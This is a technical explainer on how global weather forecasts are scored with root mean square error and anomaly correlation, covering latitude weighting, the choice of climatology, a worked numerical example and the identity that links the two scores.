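# Root mean square error and anomaly correlation as scores for global weather forecasts

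## Global forecasts and what they are compared with

A global weather forecast is a computed estimate of the atmosphere's temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point of a grid that covers the Earth, every few hours, out to ten or fifteen days ahead. Meteorologists call checking such forecasts against what happened "verification". Many forecasts are deterministic, which means that they give one value for each variable, place and time, without probabilities. Comparisons between deterministic forecasts mostly use two scores. The root mean square error (RMSE) measures how far the forecast values are from the values that occurred, giving large errors more weight than small ones. The anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) measures how well the forecast pattern of departures from normal matches the pattern that occurred.

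Suppose a forecast centre starts a forecast at 00 UTC (midnight at Greenwich) on a Monday, and someone later scores its map for 00 UTC on Saturday. The lead time, the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes, is then five days.

### From observations to an analysis

Before a model can run, the centre needs to know the state of the atmosphere on Monday at 00 UTC, everywhere and at every height. No network of instruments measures all of that. Forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) are the usual baseline in published comparisons. ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day and makes around 60 million of them available to its forecasting system after quality control, according to *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026). Most of the observations come from about 90 satellite instruments, which detect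 radiation, and the centre has to infer temperature and humidity from it. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys measure more directly, but surface stations are sparse over oceans, deserts and the polar regions.

A short forecast from the previous round, called the background, fills gaps in the observations. *Behind every forecast* (Dahoui, English and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a physically consistent estimate that already carries information from earlier observations. Data assimilation then adjusts the background towards the new observations, giving more weight to those with smaller expected errors. The result is the analysis, the best available estimate of the atmosphere at one moment. For Monday's forecast, ECMWF's operational system uses observations made within three hours of 00 UTC.

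An analysis is therefore partly a model product. It stays close to the observations where they are dense and relies more on the background forecast where they are sparse. This affects both the forecast and its evaluation, because the forecast starts from Monday's analysis and will be judged against Saturday's.

### The grid and the usual variables

Most published scores use a latitude-longitude grid, whose lines are spaced at equal angles. The World Meteorological Organization and ECMWF both use a spacing of 1.5 degrees for routine scoring, which gives 240 cells in every row. At the equator, a cell is about 167 km wide from west to east. Lines of longitude converge towards the poles, so a cell is half as wide at 60 degrees north and a little over 4 km wide at 88.5 degrees north.

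The rows poleward of 60 degrees in both hemispheres contain a third of the grid's cells but cover only about 13% of the Earth's surface. A plain average over all cells would therefore give these regions far too much weight. Scoring software avoids this by weighting each cell by its area.

Meteorologists mostly describe vertical position by pressure, measured in hectopascals (hPa), instead of altitude. Pressure falls with height, and Google Research's *FAQ* for its forecast benchmark puts the 850 hPa level at roughly 1.5 km and the 500 hPa level at roughly 5.5 km. Three variables appear in almost every table of scores.

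- **Z500** is the geopotential at 500 hPa, which amounts to the height of that pressure surface multiplied by gravity. Its maps show the broad ridges and troughs, often thousands of kilometres across, that steer weather systems outside the tropics. Tables usually give it in m²/s², and an error of 100 m²/s² is about 10 metres of height.
- **850 hPa temperature** (T850) describes the air above most of the daily heating and cooling of the ground. It shows where warm and cold air masses lie and where they meet.
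- **2 m temperature** (T2M) is the temperature at about the height of a person, and the only one of these that most people would recognise as weather. Soil, snow, cloud and terrain all affect it locally.

*WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), which presents a benchmark built by Google and ECMWF researchers, describes Z500 and T850 as particularly good tracers of the dynamics outside the tropics. A good Z500 score is therefore evidence that a forecast captured the large-scale flow well, but much weaker evidence that it predicted rain or gusts well in a given town.

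### Two kinds of model

A model then carries the analysis forward in time. A physics-based model does this by solving equations for fluid flow and heat in small time steps. ECMWF's model is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), and its high-resolution single forecast, long known as HRES, has a grid spacing of about 9 km. Clouds and radiation involve processes too small for even that grid to resolve, so the model approximates their effect on the larger scales. Running the model takes a lot of computing power; Rasp and colleagues report about 52 minutes for a 15-day run on 64 machines with 128 processor cores each.

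A machine-learning model contains only some of these equations, or none. During training it receives the analysis for one date and predicts the analysis for the next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions come close. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) describes how the trained model then uses each prediction as the input for the next. With a typical step of six hours, Saturday's map is the twentieth prediction. Some models need fewer steps. Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese company Huawei, has separate versions for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, so a 31-hour forecast takes one step of 24 hours, one of 6 and one of 1.

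Most of the computing for machine-learning weather models is done in training. GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, trained for about four weeks on 32 specialised processors and can produce a ten-day forecast on one of them in about a minute. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* gives a similar running time for the centre's machine-learning system, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS).

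These models have moved from research into daily forecasting. AIFS became operational in February 2025, and *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) lists others at the German, Canadian and US weather services. Some models are hybrids, such as NeuralGCM, which combines a conventional solver for the large-scale flow with learned components for the rest.

Machine-learning and physics-based models are less separate than the names suggest, since nearly all machine-learning models still start from an analysis that a physics-based system helped to make. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues tested how much this matters when ECMWF prepared a new version of the IFS. Over two months of early 2026, they started several models from the new version's analyses and compared the results with those of the same models started from the old ones. The physics-based forecasts improved.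 Pangu-Weather and Nvidia's FourCastNet scored about the same as before, while GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and the then current AIFS got worse. The three that got worse had all finished their training on recent operational analyses, which had presumably fitted them more closely to the old system's characteristics. For the upper-air variables, the test changed the verifying analysis as well as the starting one, so those scores mix two effects, but the surface scores against weather stations showed similar behaviour.

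ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes an experimental exception, a model that learns and forecasts directly from observations, with no analysis at either stage.

### Single forecasts, ensembles and the ensemble mean

The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting analysis grow until they spoil the forecast. Rasp and colleagues cite estimates that put the practical limit for predicting mid-latitude weather at around 10 days and the intrinsic limit at around 15. Forecast centres therefore run an ensemble of many forecasts from slightly different starting states, sometimes with small random changes to the model as well. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble has 50 members plus a control forecast, which starts from the unaltered analysis. Its machine-learning counterpart, AIFS ENS, also produces 51 forecasts. ECMWF made it operational in July 2025, a few months after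 AIFS Single, which runs one forecast at a time (ECMWF, 2025).

An ensemble gives probabilities, which need their own scores. But averaging its members at each grid point gives a single value per place and time, so the ensemble mean can be compared directly with deterministic forecasts, and it often scores very well. If half the members put a deep low over Ireland on Saturday and the other half put it over Denmark, the mean shows a wide, shallow low stretching across both, which no member predicted and which the atmosphere is unlikely to produce. Rasp and colleagues include the mean as a baseline but warn that it does not represent a realistic forecast.

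Many older tables refer to HRES, which no longer exists as a separate product. In May 2026 ECMWF (2026) removed the last duplication between HRES and the ensemble control, and in its user guide ECMWF treats the two as fully equivalent. A table that compares a new model with "HRES" therefore uses the same kind of baseline as one that compares it with "the IFS control", though perhaps from a different year and so a different version of the IFS.

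### The verifying field, and why it is so often ERA5

Global forecasts are usually scored against a gridded field, either the forecast centre's own analysis for the time being forecast or a reanalysis. The chosen field is called the verifying field. Centres also compare forecasts with observations from weather stations and balloons, but these are unevenly spread and vary in quality, and a thermometer reading in a valley may be a poor guide to the average over a grid cell.

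A reanalysis is a set of analyses that a centre makes retrospectively for a long run of past dates, using one fixed system. ECMWF upgrades the IFS once or twice a year, and each upgrade alters the analyses slightly, so the archive of operational analyses is not uniform enough for many purposes. ERA5, ECMWF's current reanalysis, applies the 2016 version of the system to observations from 1940 onwards and provides hourly fields at a resolution of 31 km. The observations still change over the decades, and many machine-learning models are trained only on the years since 1979, around when the modern satellite record begins.

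ERA5 suits training because it is long and has no gaps. Forty years at six-hour intervals give more than 58,000 complete states of the atmosphere, each with a known successor. The same properties make it convenient for scoring, and a model trained to predict the next ERA5 field is most naturally judged on how well it does so. Developers hold some years back from training so that the model is not tested on data it has already seen. In WeatherBench 2, the test year is 2020, and the versions of Pangu-Weather and GraphCast in the paper were trained on data up to 2017 and 2019, respectively.

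ERA5's double role causes other problems. ERA5 is released about five days behind real time, so a live forecast cannot start from it, although many published test forecasts do. The ERA5 analysis for 00 UTC also uses observations made up to nine hours later, compared with three hours in the operational system. Physics-based forecasts are usually compared with their own centre's operational analysis instead of ERA5, so two rows of one table may use different verifying fields. This mainly affects scores at short lead times.

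As a rule of thumb, the online guide *Forecast verification* says that errors in the verifying data do little harm as long as they are much smaller than the errors of the forecast. This is a safe assumption for Z500 at five days, since analyses represent the large-scale flow well. It is less safe for forecasts only a few hours ahead and for temperature near the ground in mountains, and it mostly fails for rain. ERA5 does not take in rainfall measurements directly, so its precipitation is largely what the underlying model produces for the weather situation, and Google Research advises against judging rainfall forecasts by it. ERA5 remains the common reference until its successor, ERA6, becomes available. ERA6 is in production with a resolution of 14 km, and its first part, covering 2007 onwards, is expected towards the end of 2027, according to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026).

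### Climatology, persistence and skill

Suppose a forecast of Saturday's 2 m temperatures is wrong by 3°C on average. Whether that is good depends on how hard those temperatures were to predict, which meteorologists judge using forecasts that need no model.

Persistence, the simplest reference forecast, assumes that the weather will not change. In the running example, it uses Monday's analysis, unchanged, as the forecast for Saturday. It is hard to beat an hour ahead but poor after a few days. Climatology is the average weather for the place, time of year and time of day over a reference period such as 30 years. It never includes a storm or a cold spell, but it is no worse for next month than for tomorrow. According to ECMWF (2015), the RMSE of persistence eventually levels off 41% above that of climatology, because persistence keeps predicting weather systems that have since moved on. The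 RMSE of a realistic single model forecast reaches the same level as that of persistence once the forecast has lost all connection with the actual weather.

Accuracy is how close a forecast is to what occurred, and skill is its accuracy relative to a reference forecast. If climatology misses Saturday's temperatures by 4°C in some region, a forecast that misses by 3°C reduces the error by a quarter. In a part of the tropics where temperatures hardly vary, climatology might miss by only 1.5°C. A forecast that also misses by 1.5°C there has no skill, even though its error is half as large as the first forecast's.

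Climatology is also the zero point for anomalies. An anomaly is a value minus its climatology, so 12°C at a place and hour where 8°C is normal is an anomaly of +4°C. The ACC compares anomalies because, with raw values, any forecast with a warm equator and cold poles, or a warm July and a cold January, would correlate strongly with the truth even if it contained no information about the day's weather. With the normal values subtracted, climatology scores zero, and ECMWF's 2015 guide accordingly treats the ACC as a kind of skill score relative to climate. The RMSE has no built-in reference, so judging skill from it requires the RMSE of climatology or persistence for the same variable, region and season.

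## How the two scores are computed

Both scores compare forecast maps with their verifying fields for the same variable, height and time, on a common grid. Maps on finer grids must first be converted to that grid. Rasp and colleagues do this by averaging the fine cells, weighting each by how much of the coarse cell it covers. The formulas below are for one variable at one lead time, and the calculation is repeated for every entry in a published table.

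The grid has N points, numbered i, and the test period has T forecast starts, or cases, numbered t. At point i in case t, fₜᵢ is the forecast value, oₜᵢ is the verifying value and cₜᵢ is the climatology. The weight of point i is wᵢ, and Σ means a sum over the index written after it. In WeatherBench 2, N is 240 × 121 = 29,040 and T is 732, from two starts a day through the leap year 2020. A single RMSE for five-day forecasts therefore combines about 21 million differences between forecast and verifying values.

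### Latitude weights

A cell on an even latitude-longitude grid shrinks towards the pole in proportion to the cosine of its latitude φ. The usual weight is that cosine divided by its average over the grid:

wᵢ = cos φᵢ / mean(cos φ)

The division makes the average weight 1. On the 1.5-degree grid, a point on the equator gets a weight of 1.58, a point at 60 degrees latitude gets 0.79, and a point at 88.5 degrees gets 0.04.

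The exact form uses the cell's edges. The area of a sphere between two latitudes is proportional to the difference of their sines, so for a cell that runs from φ₁ up to φ₂:

wᵢ = (sin φ₂ − sin φ₁) / mean(sin φ₂ − sin φ₁)

The share of the Earth's surface poleward of 60 degrees is 1 − sin 60°, or 13.4%. A latitude-longitude grid with evenly spaced rows has a third of its rows there, so an unweighted average gives these regions about two and a half times the weight they should have.

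For a cell of height Δ centred on latitude φ, the difference of sines equals 2 sin(Δ/2) cos φ. The factor 2 sin(Δ/2) is the same in every row and almost cancels in the division, so the two forms can differ noticeably only where a row is not in the middle of its cell. The 1.5-degree grid used by the scripts in WeatherBench 2's *Official Evaluation* has such a row at each pole. Cosine weights give these rows zero weight, while the exact form gives each the half-height cell from 89.25 to 90 degrees, with about an eighth of the weight of the next row. Both polar rows together then carry less than 0.01% of the total weight, too little to affect a global score noticeably. The benchmark's coarse 64 × 32 grid has its outermost rows at 87.19 degrees, according to WeatherBench 2's *Evaluation Quickstart*. Every row there is centred in its cell, so the two forms give identical weights.

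Rasp and colleagues use the exact form. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), whose rules govern the scores that forecast centres exchange, uses cosines. WMO's *Standardized Verification of Deterministic NWP Products* (2012; NWP is numerical weather prediction) also weights every station equally when a centre scores forecasts against observations.

In practice, mistakes in the weighting come from small details. Most software takes angles in radians, so latitudes in degrees must be converted first. Some papers, among them *VarteX* (2024) and *PIANO* (2025), which both present machine-learning forecast models, print the weight as cos(h), where h is the row's index, but the correct weight is the cosine of the row's latitude. If the weights do not average one, dividing the weighted sum of squared errors by the number of points gives the wrong RMSE. The ACC is unaffected because any common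 factor in the weights cancels.

The 850 hPa level lies below ground in high mountains, where models still supply interpolated values that correspond to no real air. Rasp and colleagues therefore multiply each point's weight by the fraction of the time that the point is normally above ground. They take this fraction from climatology because, if the mask depended on the forecast or the verifying field, a model trained on the score could learn biased predictions. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024), the paper on Microsoft's Aurora, handles gaps in ocean-wave data by averaging only over points where the verifying field has a value and rescaling the remaining weights to average one.

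### Root mean square error

Subtract the verifying value from the forecast at every point, square the difference, multiply by the weight, average over points and cases, and take the square root:

RMSE = √( (1/(T·N)) Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢ (fₜᵢ − oₜᵢ)² )

The result has the units of the variable, and climatology plays no part in it.

Wind has an eastward component u and a northward component v. The vector RMSE replaces the squared difference by the sum of the squared differences in u and v:

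RMSE (wind vector) = √( (1/(T·N)) Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢ ((uᶠₜᵢ − uᵒₜᵢ)² + (vᶠₜᵢ − vᵒₜᵢ)²) )

The superscripts mark forecast and verifying values. If u alone has an RMSE of 3 m/s and v alone 4 m/s, the vector RMSE is 5 m/s. The vector RMSE differs from the RMSE of wind speed. If the forecast wind is 10 m/s from the west and the actual wind is 10 m/s from the south, the speed error is zero but the vector error is about 14 m/s. WMO requires the vector form. WeatherBench 2 uses it for its headline score at 850 hPa but uses the RMSE of wind speed at 10 m above the ground, so readers of its tables have to check which one a column contains.

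With more than one case, the position of the square root also matters. The formula above takes one root at the end. The alternative computes an RMSE for each case and averages those:

RMSE (mean of roots) = (1/T) Σₜ √( (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ (fₜᵢ − oₜᵢ)² )

For two cases with RMSEs of 1 K and 3 K, averaging the RMSEs gives 2 K, while averaging their squares and then taking the root gives √((1 + 9)/2), or 2.24 K. The square of the second result always equals the square of the first plus the variance of the RMSEs across cases, so the first is never larger. Rasp and colleagues found that the two methods differ by less than 2% on average, which is about the difference expected when the standard deviation of the RMSEs is a fifth of their mean.

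WMO and WeatherBench 2 average the squared errors over all forecasts and then take the square root. The original WeatherBench, from 2020, took the square root for each forecast and then averaged the results. *GraphCast* (2022) does the same for its main results, but averages before taking the root for its maps of error by location. GraphCast's developers needed a separate value for each forecast for a significance test that compares their model with HRES at each start time.

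Some tables report a rescaled RMSE. *VeinCast* (2026), another paper on a machine-learning model, divides the RMSE of each field by that field's standard deviation in the training data and averages over all 69 fields. This gives a single number without units, in which a humidity field counts as much as Z500.

### Building a climatology

The ACC needs a normal value for every point, date and hour. Rasp and colleagues build theirs from ERA5 for 1990–2019. A plain average for 00 UTC on 15 March would use 30 values, one from each year. If temperatures at some place typically stray 5°C from normal, an average of 30 is still uncertain by almost 1°C, and the climatology would jump about from one day to the next for no physical reason. The benchmark therefore also uses the neighbouring days, in a window of 61 days whose weights fall linearly to zero:

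c(d, h) = Σᵧ Σₖ vₖ x(y, d + k, h) / Σᵧ Σₖ vₖ, with vₖ = 1 − |k|/30

Here x is the ERA5 value at the grid point, y the year, d the day of the year, h the hour, and k the offset in days from d, ranging from −30 to 30. For 15 March, values from that day have a weight of 1, those from 28 February and 30 March a weight of one half, and those from 13 February and 14 April a weight of zero. Each normal value draws on 1,770 analyses, all for the same hour of the day.

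Rasp and colleagues point out that smoothing in time also flattens the seasons slightly. This window reduces the amplitude of a pure yearly sine wave by about 2%, or roughly 0.3°C where midsummer is 15°C warmer than the annual mean. They also make no correction for climate change. The reference period is centred on the start of 2005, so a temperature forecast for 2020 and its verifying field will both tend to be above normal.

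The benchmark's scripts use this ERA5 climatology even when they score HRES against its own analysis, so any constant difference between the operational analysis and ERA5 becomes part of both the forecast anomaly and the analysis anomaly.

Other climatologies are also common. WMO requires all centres to use the daily climatology it supplies, which has separate values for 00 and 12 UTC. According to ECMWF (2011), this climatology comes from ERA-Interim, the reanalysis before ERA5, and was one of the changes in a revision that also moved the standard grid from 2.5 to 1.5 degrees. *GraphCast* uses ERA5 for 1993–2016 and gives one mean per day of the year. The Aurora paper also defines its climatology as the daily mean for each date. As written, neither definition separates the hours of the day, so the anomalies of 2 m temperature would include the ordinary difference between afternoon and night.

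*One2N* (2026), which presents a model with a much finer grid, computes its climatology from operational HRES analyses for 2016–2020, with a window of 30 days on either side and a separate mean for each of four hours of the day. Five years is short for a climatology, but the normal values must have a spacing of 0.07 degrees, and HRES has only run at about that resolution since 2016.

### Anomaly correlation coefficient

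Subtract the climatology from both fields to get the forecast anomaly f′ = f − c and the verifying anomaly o′ = o − c. For one case, the uncentred ACC is:

ACC = Σᵢ wᵢ f′ᵢ o′ᵢ / √( Σᵢ wᵢ f′ᵢ² · Σᵢ wᵢ o′ᵢ² )

The numerator of the anomaly correlation increases where the two anomalies have the same sign and decreases where they have opposite signs. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. Dividing either sum under the root by N and taking the square root gives the activity of that field, which is the typical size of its anomalies. WMO calls the activity the rms anomaly and recommends that centres report it for both forecasts and analyses alongside the required scores.

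A forecast of pure climatology has no anomalies, so the anomaly correlation formula gives zero divided by zero. By convention, such a forecast usually scores zero, but *One2N* leaves the value undefined.

The WMO definition has one more step. It first subtracts from each anomaly field its own weighted mean over the area being scored. With Mf and Mo for the two means:

ACC (centred) = Σᵢ wᵢ (f′ᵢ − Mf)(o′ᵢ − Mo) / √( Σᵢ wᵢ (f′ᵢ − Mf)² · Σᵢ wᵢ (o′ᵢ − Mo)² )

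ECMWF, WMO's lead centre for these scores, publishes the same definition and refers centres to appendix 2.2.34 of WMO's forecasting manual for the standard itself.

Centring removes any error that is the same everywhere. A forecast that is 2 K too warm at every point but otherwise perfect has a centred ACC of exactly 1 and, normally, a lower uncentred ACC. Centring also removes any warmth that both fields share, which the uncentred form counts as agreement. The effect is usually small over the whole globe, because the area means are small, but it can be large in a regional score. An example is when all of Europe is 6 K above normal and the forecast predicts this correctly but puts the hottest area in the wrong country.

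Readers cannot tell from the score's name whether a paper uses the centred or uncentred form. Rasp and colleagues describe theirs as the Pearson correlation of the anomalies, which normally implies centring, but their formula is uncentred. Anyone who applies a standard correlation function to the anomalies will get the centred form, probably without area weights. The centred form is also used outside forecast centres. *SEEDS* (2023), on a machine-learning method for generating ensembles, and *Deep Learning Weather Models for Subregional Ocean Forecasting* (2025) both print the centred formula.

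There are three ways to get from single cases to a yearly figure. WeatherBench 2 averages the case values. Some papers pool instead, which means that they run each of the three sums over all points and all cases before dividing:

ACC (pooled) = Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢ f′ₜᵢ o′ₜᵢ / √( Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢ f′ₜᵢ² · Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢ o′ₜᵢ² )

WMO asks centres to transform each correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), average the z values and convert the average back to a correlation. The transformation stretches the scale near 1, where correlations bunch together.

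Suppose a winter case with large anomalies has an ACC of 0.9, and a summer case with anomalies half as large has an ACC of 0.5. The two can validly be summarized by their plain average of 0.70, their transformed average of 0.77, or their pooled value of 0.82. The pooled value is closer to the winter score because the winter case contributes four times as much to the sums.

Comparisons of two models often show a relative difference instead of the score itself. *GraphCast* divides the difference in RMSE by the baseline's RMSE, and the difference in ACC by 1 minus the baseline's ACC. If the RMSE falls from 500 to 460 m²/s², the relative difference is −8%. If the ACC rises from 0.90 to 0.92, it is +20%, since the new model has closed a fifth of the gap to a perfect score.

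### A worked example

A small example grid has rows at 10, 50 and 80 degrees north, with two points in each row. The cosines of these latitudes are 0.985, 0.643 and 0.174, and their mean is 0.600. Dividing each cosine by this mean gives the weight for each point in that row. All anomalies are in kelvin.

| Latitude | Weight | Verifying anomalies o′ | Forecast anomalies f′ | Errors f′ − o′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
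| 10° | 1.640 | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 50° | 1.071 | 4, −2 | 2, −3 | −2, −1 |
| 80° | 0.289 | 6, −6 | 0, −2 | −6, 4 |

The errors in anomalies equal the errors in temperature, because subtracting the same climatology from both fields leaves their difference unchanged. The squared errors in each row add up to 1, 5 and 52. The weighted sum is 1.640 × 1 + 1.071 × 5 + 0.289 × 52 = 22.03. Dividing by the six points gives 3.67, and the square root of that is the RMSE, 1.92 K.

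Without weights, the squared errors sum to 58 and the RMSE is 3.11 K. The row at 80 degrees supplies 90% of the squared error. With weights, that row has less than a tenth of the area weight but still supplies 68% of the squared error, because squaring makes its two large errors count heavily. Using the raw cosines without normalising them, but still dividing by six, would give an RMSE of 1.48 K.

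The ACC needs three sums for each row.

| Latitude | Sum of f′ × o′ | Sum of f′² | Sum of o′² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10° | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 50° | 14 | 13 | 20 |
| 80° | 12 | 4 | 72 |
| Weighted total | 20.10 | 16.71 | 45.52 |

The uncentred ACC is 20.10 / √(16.71 × 45.52) = 0.73. Without weighting, the totals are 27, 18 and 94, which give 0.66. Weighting raises the score here because it reduces the influence of the row at 80 degrees, where the forecast anomalies are much too small.

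The centred form of the ACC subtracts the weighted mean anomaly from each field. This mean is almost exactly zero for the forecast and 0.36 K for the verifying field, and centring raises the ACC only from 0.729 to 0.735. The activities are √(16.71/6) = 1.67 K for the forecast and √(45.52/6) = 2.75 K for the verifying field.

### Which mean the papers subtract

ACC formulas are similar across papers and usually differ most in how they define c. Many machine-learning papers set c to one long-term mean per grid point, the same in January as in July. *ClimateLLM* (2025) does this even though its data come from WeatherBench 2, which publishes a seasonal climatology.

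If anomalies are computed from a single annual mean at each point, they include the seasonal cycle. In January, nearly every point in the northern mid-latitudes is colder than its annual mean and nearly every point in the southern mid-latitudes is warmer. The verifying field has this pattern, and so does the forecast, because it started from a January analysis a few days earlier. This pattern alone makes the two correlate strongly, even if the forecast predicts the day's weather poorly.

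Suppose that on the toy grid the day's normal temperature is below the annual mean by 1 K at 10 degrees, 8 K at 50 degrees and 15 K at 80 degrees. Subtracting the annual mean instead of the day's climatology adds −1, −8 and −15 K to both sets of anomalies. The errors do not change, so the RMSE is still 1.92 K, but the uncentred ACC rises from 0.73 to 0.97. Centring lowers it only to 0.94, because the seasonal departure varies with latitude. Centring would help even less on a global grid, since the departures in the two hemispheres have opposite signs and partly cancel in the mean. On the toy grid, a forecast of the day's climatology, which contains no information about the actual weather, would have an ACC of 0.92.

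The effect of subtracting a long-term mean depends on S, the typical size of the seasonal departure, and A, the typical size of the true anomalies, which is assumed to be the same in the forecast and the verifying field. If r is the ACC with a proper climatology, and the seasonal pattern is unrelated to the day's anomalies, subtracting a long-term mean instead gives an ACC of (S² + rA²)/(S² + A²). Where S is twice A, an r of 0.6 becomes 0.92 and an r of 0.8 becomes 0.96, so the difference between the two forecasts shrinks to a fifth of its size. In the tropics, where S is small for most variables, the ACC changes little.

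The underlying problem predates machine-learning forecasts. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagined a planet with two islands where forecasting is impossible. Temperatures have a mean of +α on one island and −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1 on each, and every forecast is a random draw from its own island's distribution. They generated 40,000 days of data for each value of α and scored forecasts of whether the temperature would be above zero. When the islands were pooled, three common skill scores rose with α, although no forecast contained any information about the day's weather. Hamill and Juras did not test the ACC, but the formula above covers their set-up with S = α, A = 1 and r = 0, and gives an ACC of 0.8 for α = 2. They recommended scoring each climate separately. For the ACC, subtracting the correct climatology for each place and date serves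 the same purpose.

Some papers compute the climatological mean from the data they evaluate on. *VarteX* defines climatology as the time average over the whole test set, and *PIANO* averages the verifying values it scores against. *Task-Adaptive Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Weather Foundation Models* (2025) uses the mean of the true values over the dataset. *PROLA* (2026), a paper on turning coarse forecasts into finer ones, also subtracts a time mean of the true fields in its main global benchmark, but for rain it uses a climatology from the training period.

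If the test set spans whole years, using its mean as the zero point leaves the seasonal cycle in the anomalies, just as a long-term mean does. The zero point also depends on which dates the test includes. In a test on a single unusually warm month, the warmth becomes part of the mean, so a forecast gets no credit for predicting it. Adding a second month would change the ACC of every forecast in the first. The zero point also contains information from after the forecast started, unlike a climatology from earlier years.

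Papers closer to forecast-centre practice mostly use a seasonal climatology. *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025), for example, indexes it by day of year and time of day, as WeatherBench 2 does. The table lists some published combinations.

| Source | Mean subtracted for the ACC | Centred | Cases combined in the ACC | RMSE over cases |
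| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WMO | Common daily climatology | Yes | Average of transformed values | Root of the mean |
| Rasp and colleagues | ERA5 1990–2019, by day and hour | No | Average of case values | Root of the mean |
| *GraphCast* | ERA5 1993–2016, by day | No | Average of case values | Mean of the roots |
| *One2N* | HRES analyses 2016–2020, by day and hour | No | Average of case values | Mean of the roots |
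| *VarteX* | Mean of the test set | No | Pooled | Mean of the roots |
| *PIANO* | Mean of the evaluated data | No | Pooled | Mean of the roots |

Comparing an ACC of 0.95 from the last two rows with one of 0.85 from the second row does not show which model is better. Fixed thresholds have the same problem. Rasp and colleagues and the FastNet paper both repeat the rule that a forecast stops being useful for predicting the positions of large weather systems once its ACC falls below 0.6. That rule assumes anomalies from a seasonal climatology. If the scorer subtracted an annual mean instead, a forecast of only normal temperatures would score well above 0.6 on the toy grid.

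## What the mathematics says each score measures

The RMSE and the ACC are both calculated from the same two maps of anomalies, one for the forecast and one for the verifying field. One equation links the two scores, and its only other terms are the sizes of the anomalies in each map. Most of what a table of scores can and cannot show follows from that equation.

### The identity

As in the worked example, the error at any point is f′ − o′. Its square is f′² + o′² − 2f′o′. Now take the area-weighted mean of each term. The mean of f′² is the square of the forecast activity F, and the mean of o′² is the square of the verifying activity A. The mean of f′o′ equals F·A·ACC, by the definition of the uncentred ACC. Therefore:

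RMSE² = F² + A² − 2·F·A·ACC

Bonavita and Geer (2025), in *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*, draw this as a triangle with climatology, forecast and verifying field at its corners. The sides have lengths F, A and RMSE, and the ACC is the cosine of the angle at the climatology corner, so the identity is the cosine rule. The six-point example above had F = 1.67 K, A = 2.75 K and an ACC of 0.73. The identity gives a squared RMSE of 2.79 + 7.59 − 6.70 = 3.67 K², so the RMSE is 1.92 K, as before.

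The identity is exact for a single case. It is also exact for many cases if the ACC and both activities are computed from pooled sums and the square root for the RMSE is taken once, after averaging. With other ways of averaging, it is only approximate. For the centred ACC, F and A become standard deviations about the area means, and the squared difference between those means, (Mf − Mo)², is added to the right-hand side.

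If forecast and verifying field are equally active, the identity reduces to:

ACC = 1 − RMSE² / (2A²)

*An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* (Thorpe, Bauer and colleagues, 2013) gives typical values of 94 m for activity, 53 m for RMSE and 83% for ACC in six-day forecasts of 500 hPa height in the northern extratropics. The formula gives an ACC of 84%. For forecasts with the older ERA-Interim system, which had an RMSE of 62 m, the formula and the paper both give 78%. The one-point difference in the first case is not surprising, since the paper's values are 12-month averages taken from graphs and ECMWF uses the centred ACC.

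A reader who knows RMSE, ACC and A can also work backwards to the forecast activity, which many tables omit:

F = A·ACC ± √(RMSE² − A²(1 − ACC²))

There are usually two solutions, but often only one is plausible. The expression under the root cannot be negative, so no forecast can have an RMSE below A√(1 − ACC²). If a table lists an RMSE further below this limit than rounding can explain, its cases were combined in incompatible ways, a different climatology was used for A, or the table contains a mistake.

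### Reference points and saturation

A forecast of pure climatology has F = 0, so its RMSE is A. For a forecast with realistic activity, F = A, the RMSE equals A when the ACC is 0.5. Below that, the forecast has larger errors than a table of normal values, even though its anomalies still correlate positively with the real ones. (The usual limit of 0.6 for useful forecasts is empirical and does not come from this algebra.)

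A forecast beats climatology on RMSE when its ACC exceeds F/(2A), where F and A are the root mean square sizes of the forecast and observed anomalies. The break-even ACC therefore depends on how active the forecast is. If the forecast anomalies are only 60% as large as the observed ones, any ACC above 0.3 is enough.

When F = A and the ACC is 0, the RMSE is √2·A, the level 41% above climatology mentioned earlier. ECMWF's *Forecast Error Growth* describes this level as the difference between two randomly chosen atmospheric states. Half of the squared error comes from real anomalies missing from the forecast, and half from forecast anomalies that did not occur. If a forecast's anomalies fade as its skill disappears, as those of an ensemble mean do, its RMSE levels off at A instead. At long lead times, its RMSE is therefore well below that of a single forecast, although neither forecast contains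 any information by then.

The identity also shows how the weather itself affects the scores. If a forecast has an RMSE of 50 m in both a winter month with an activity of 100 m and a summer month with an activity of 60 m, its ACC is 0.88 in winter and 0.65 in summer. Near the values that Thorpe and colleagues give, the ACC rises by one percentage point if either the RMSE falls by 1.7 m or the activity grows by 2.9 m, with the other unchanged. One period's forecasts can therefore be better than another's by one score and worse by the other. ECMWF (2015) notes that blocked flow, in which a stationary high diverts the westerly winds, easily produces a high RMSE together with a high ACC. When the flow is close to normal, both tend to be low.

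### Damping the anomalies

Multiplying every forecast anomaly by the same positive number α doesn't change the ACC, because α cancels from the numerator and denominator. A forecast with the right pattern but anomalies three times their true size therefore has a perfect ACC of 1, but its RMSE is 2A, twice that of climatology.

The squared error becomes α²F² + A² − 2αFA·ACC. This is a parabola in α, with its minimum where αF = A·ACC. The smallest possible RMSE for a given ACC is therefore A√(1 − ACC²). *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) derives the same optimum for one partly predictable variable, in which the prediction's standard deviation equals the true standard deviation multiplied by the correlation.

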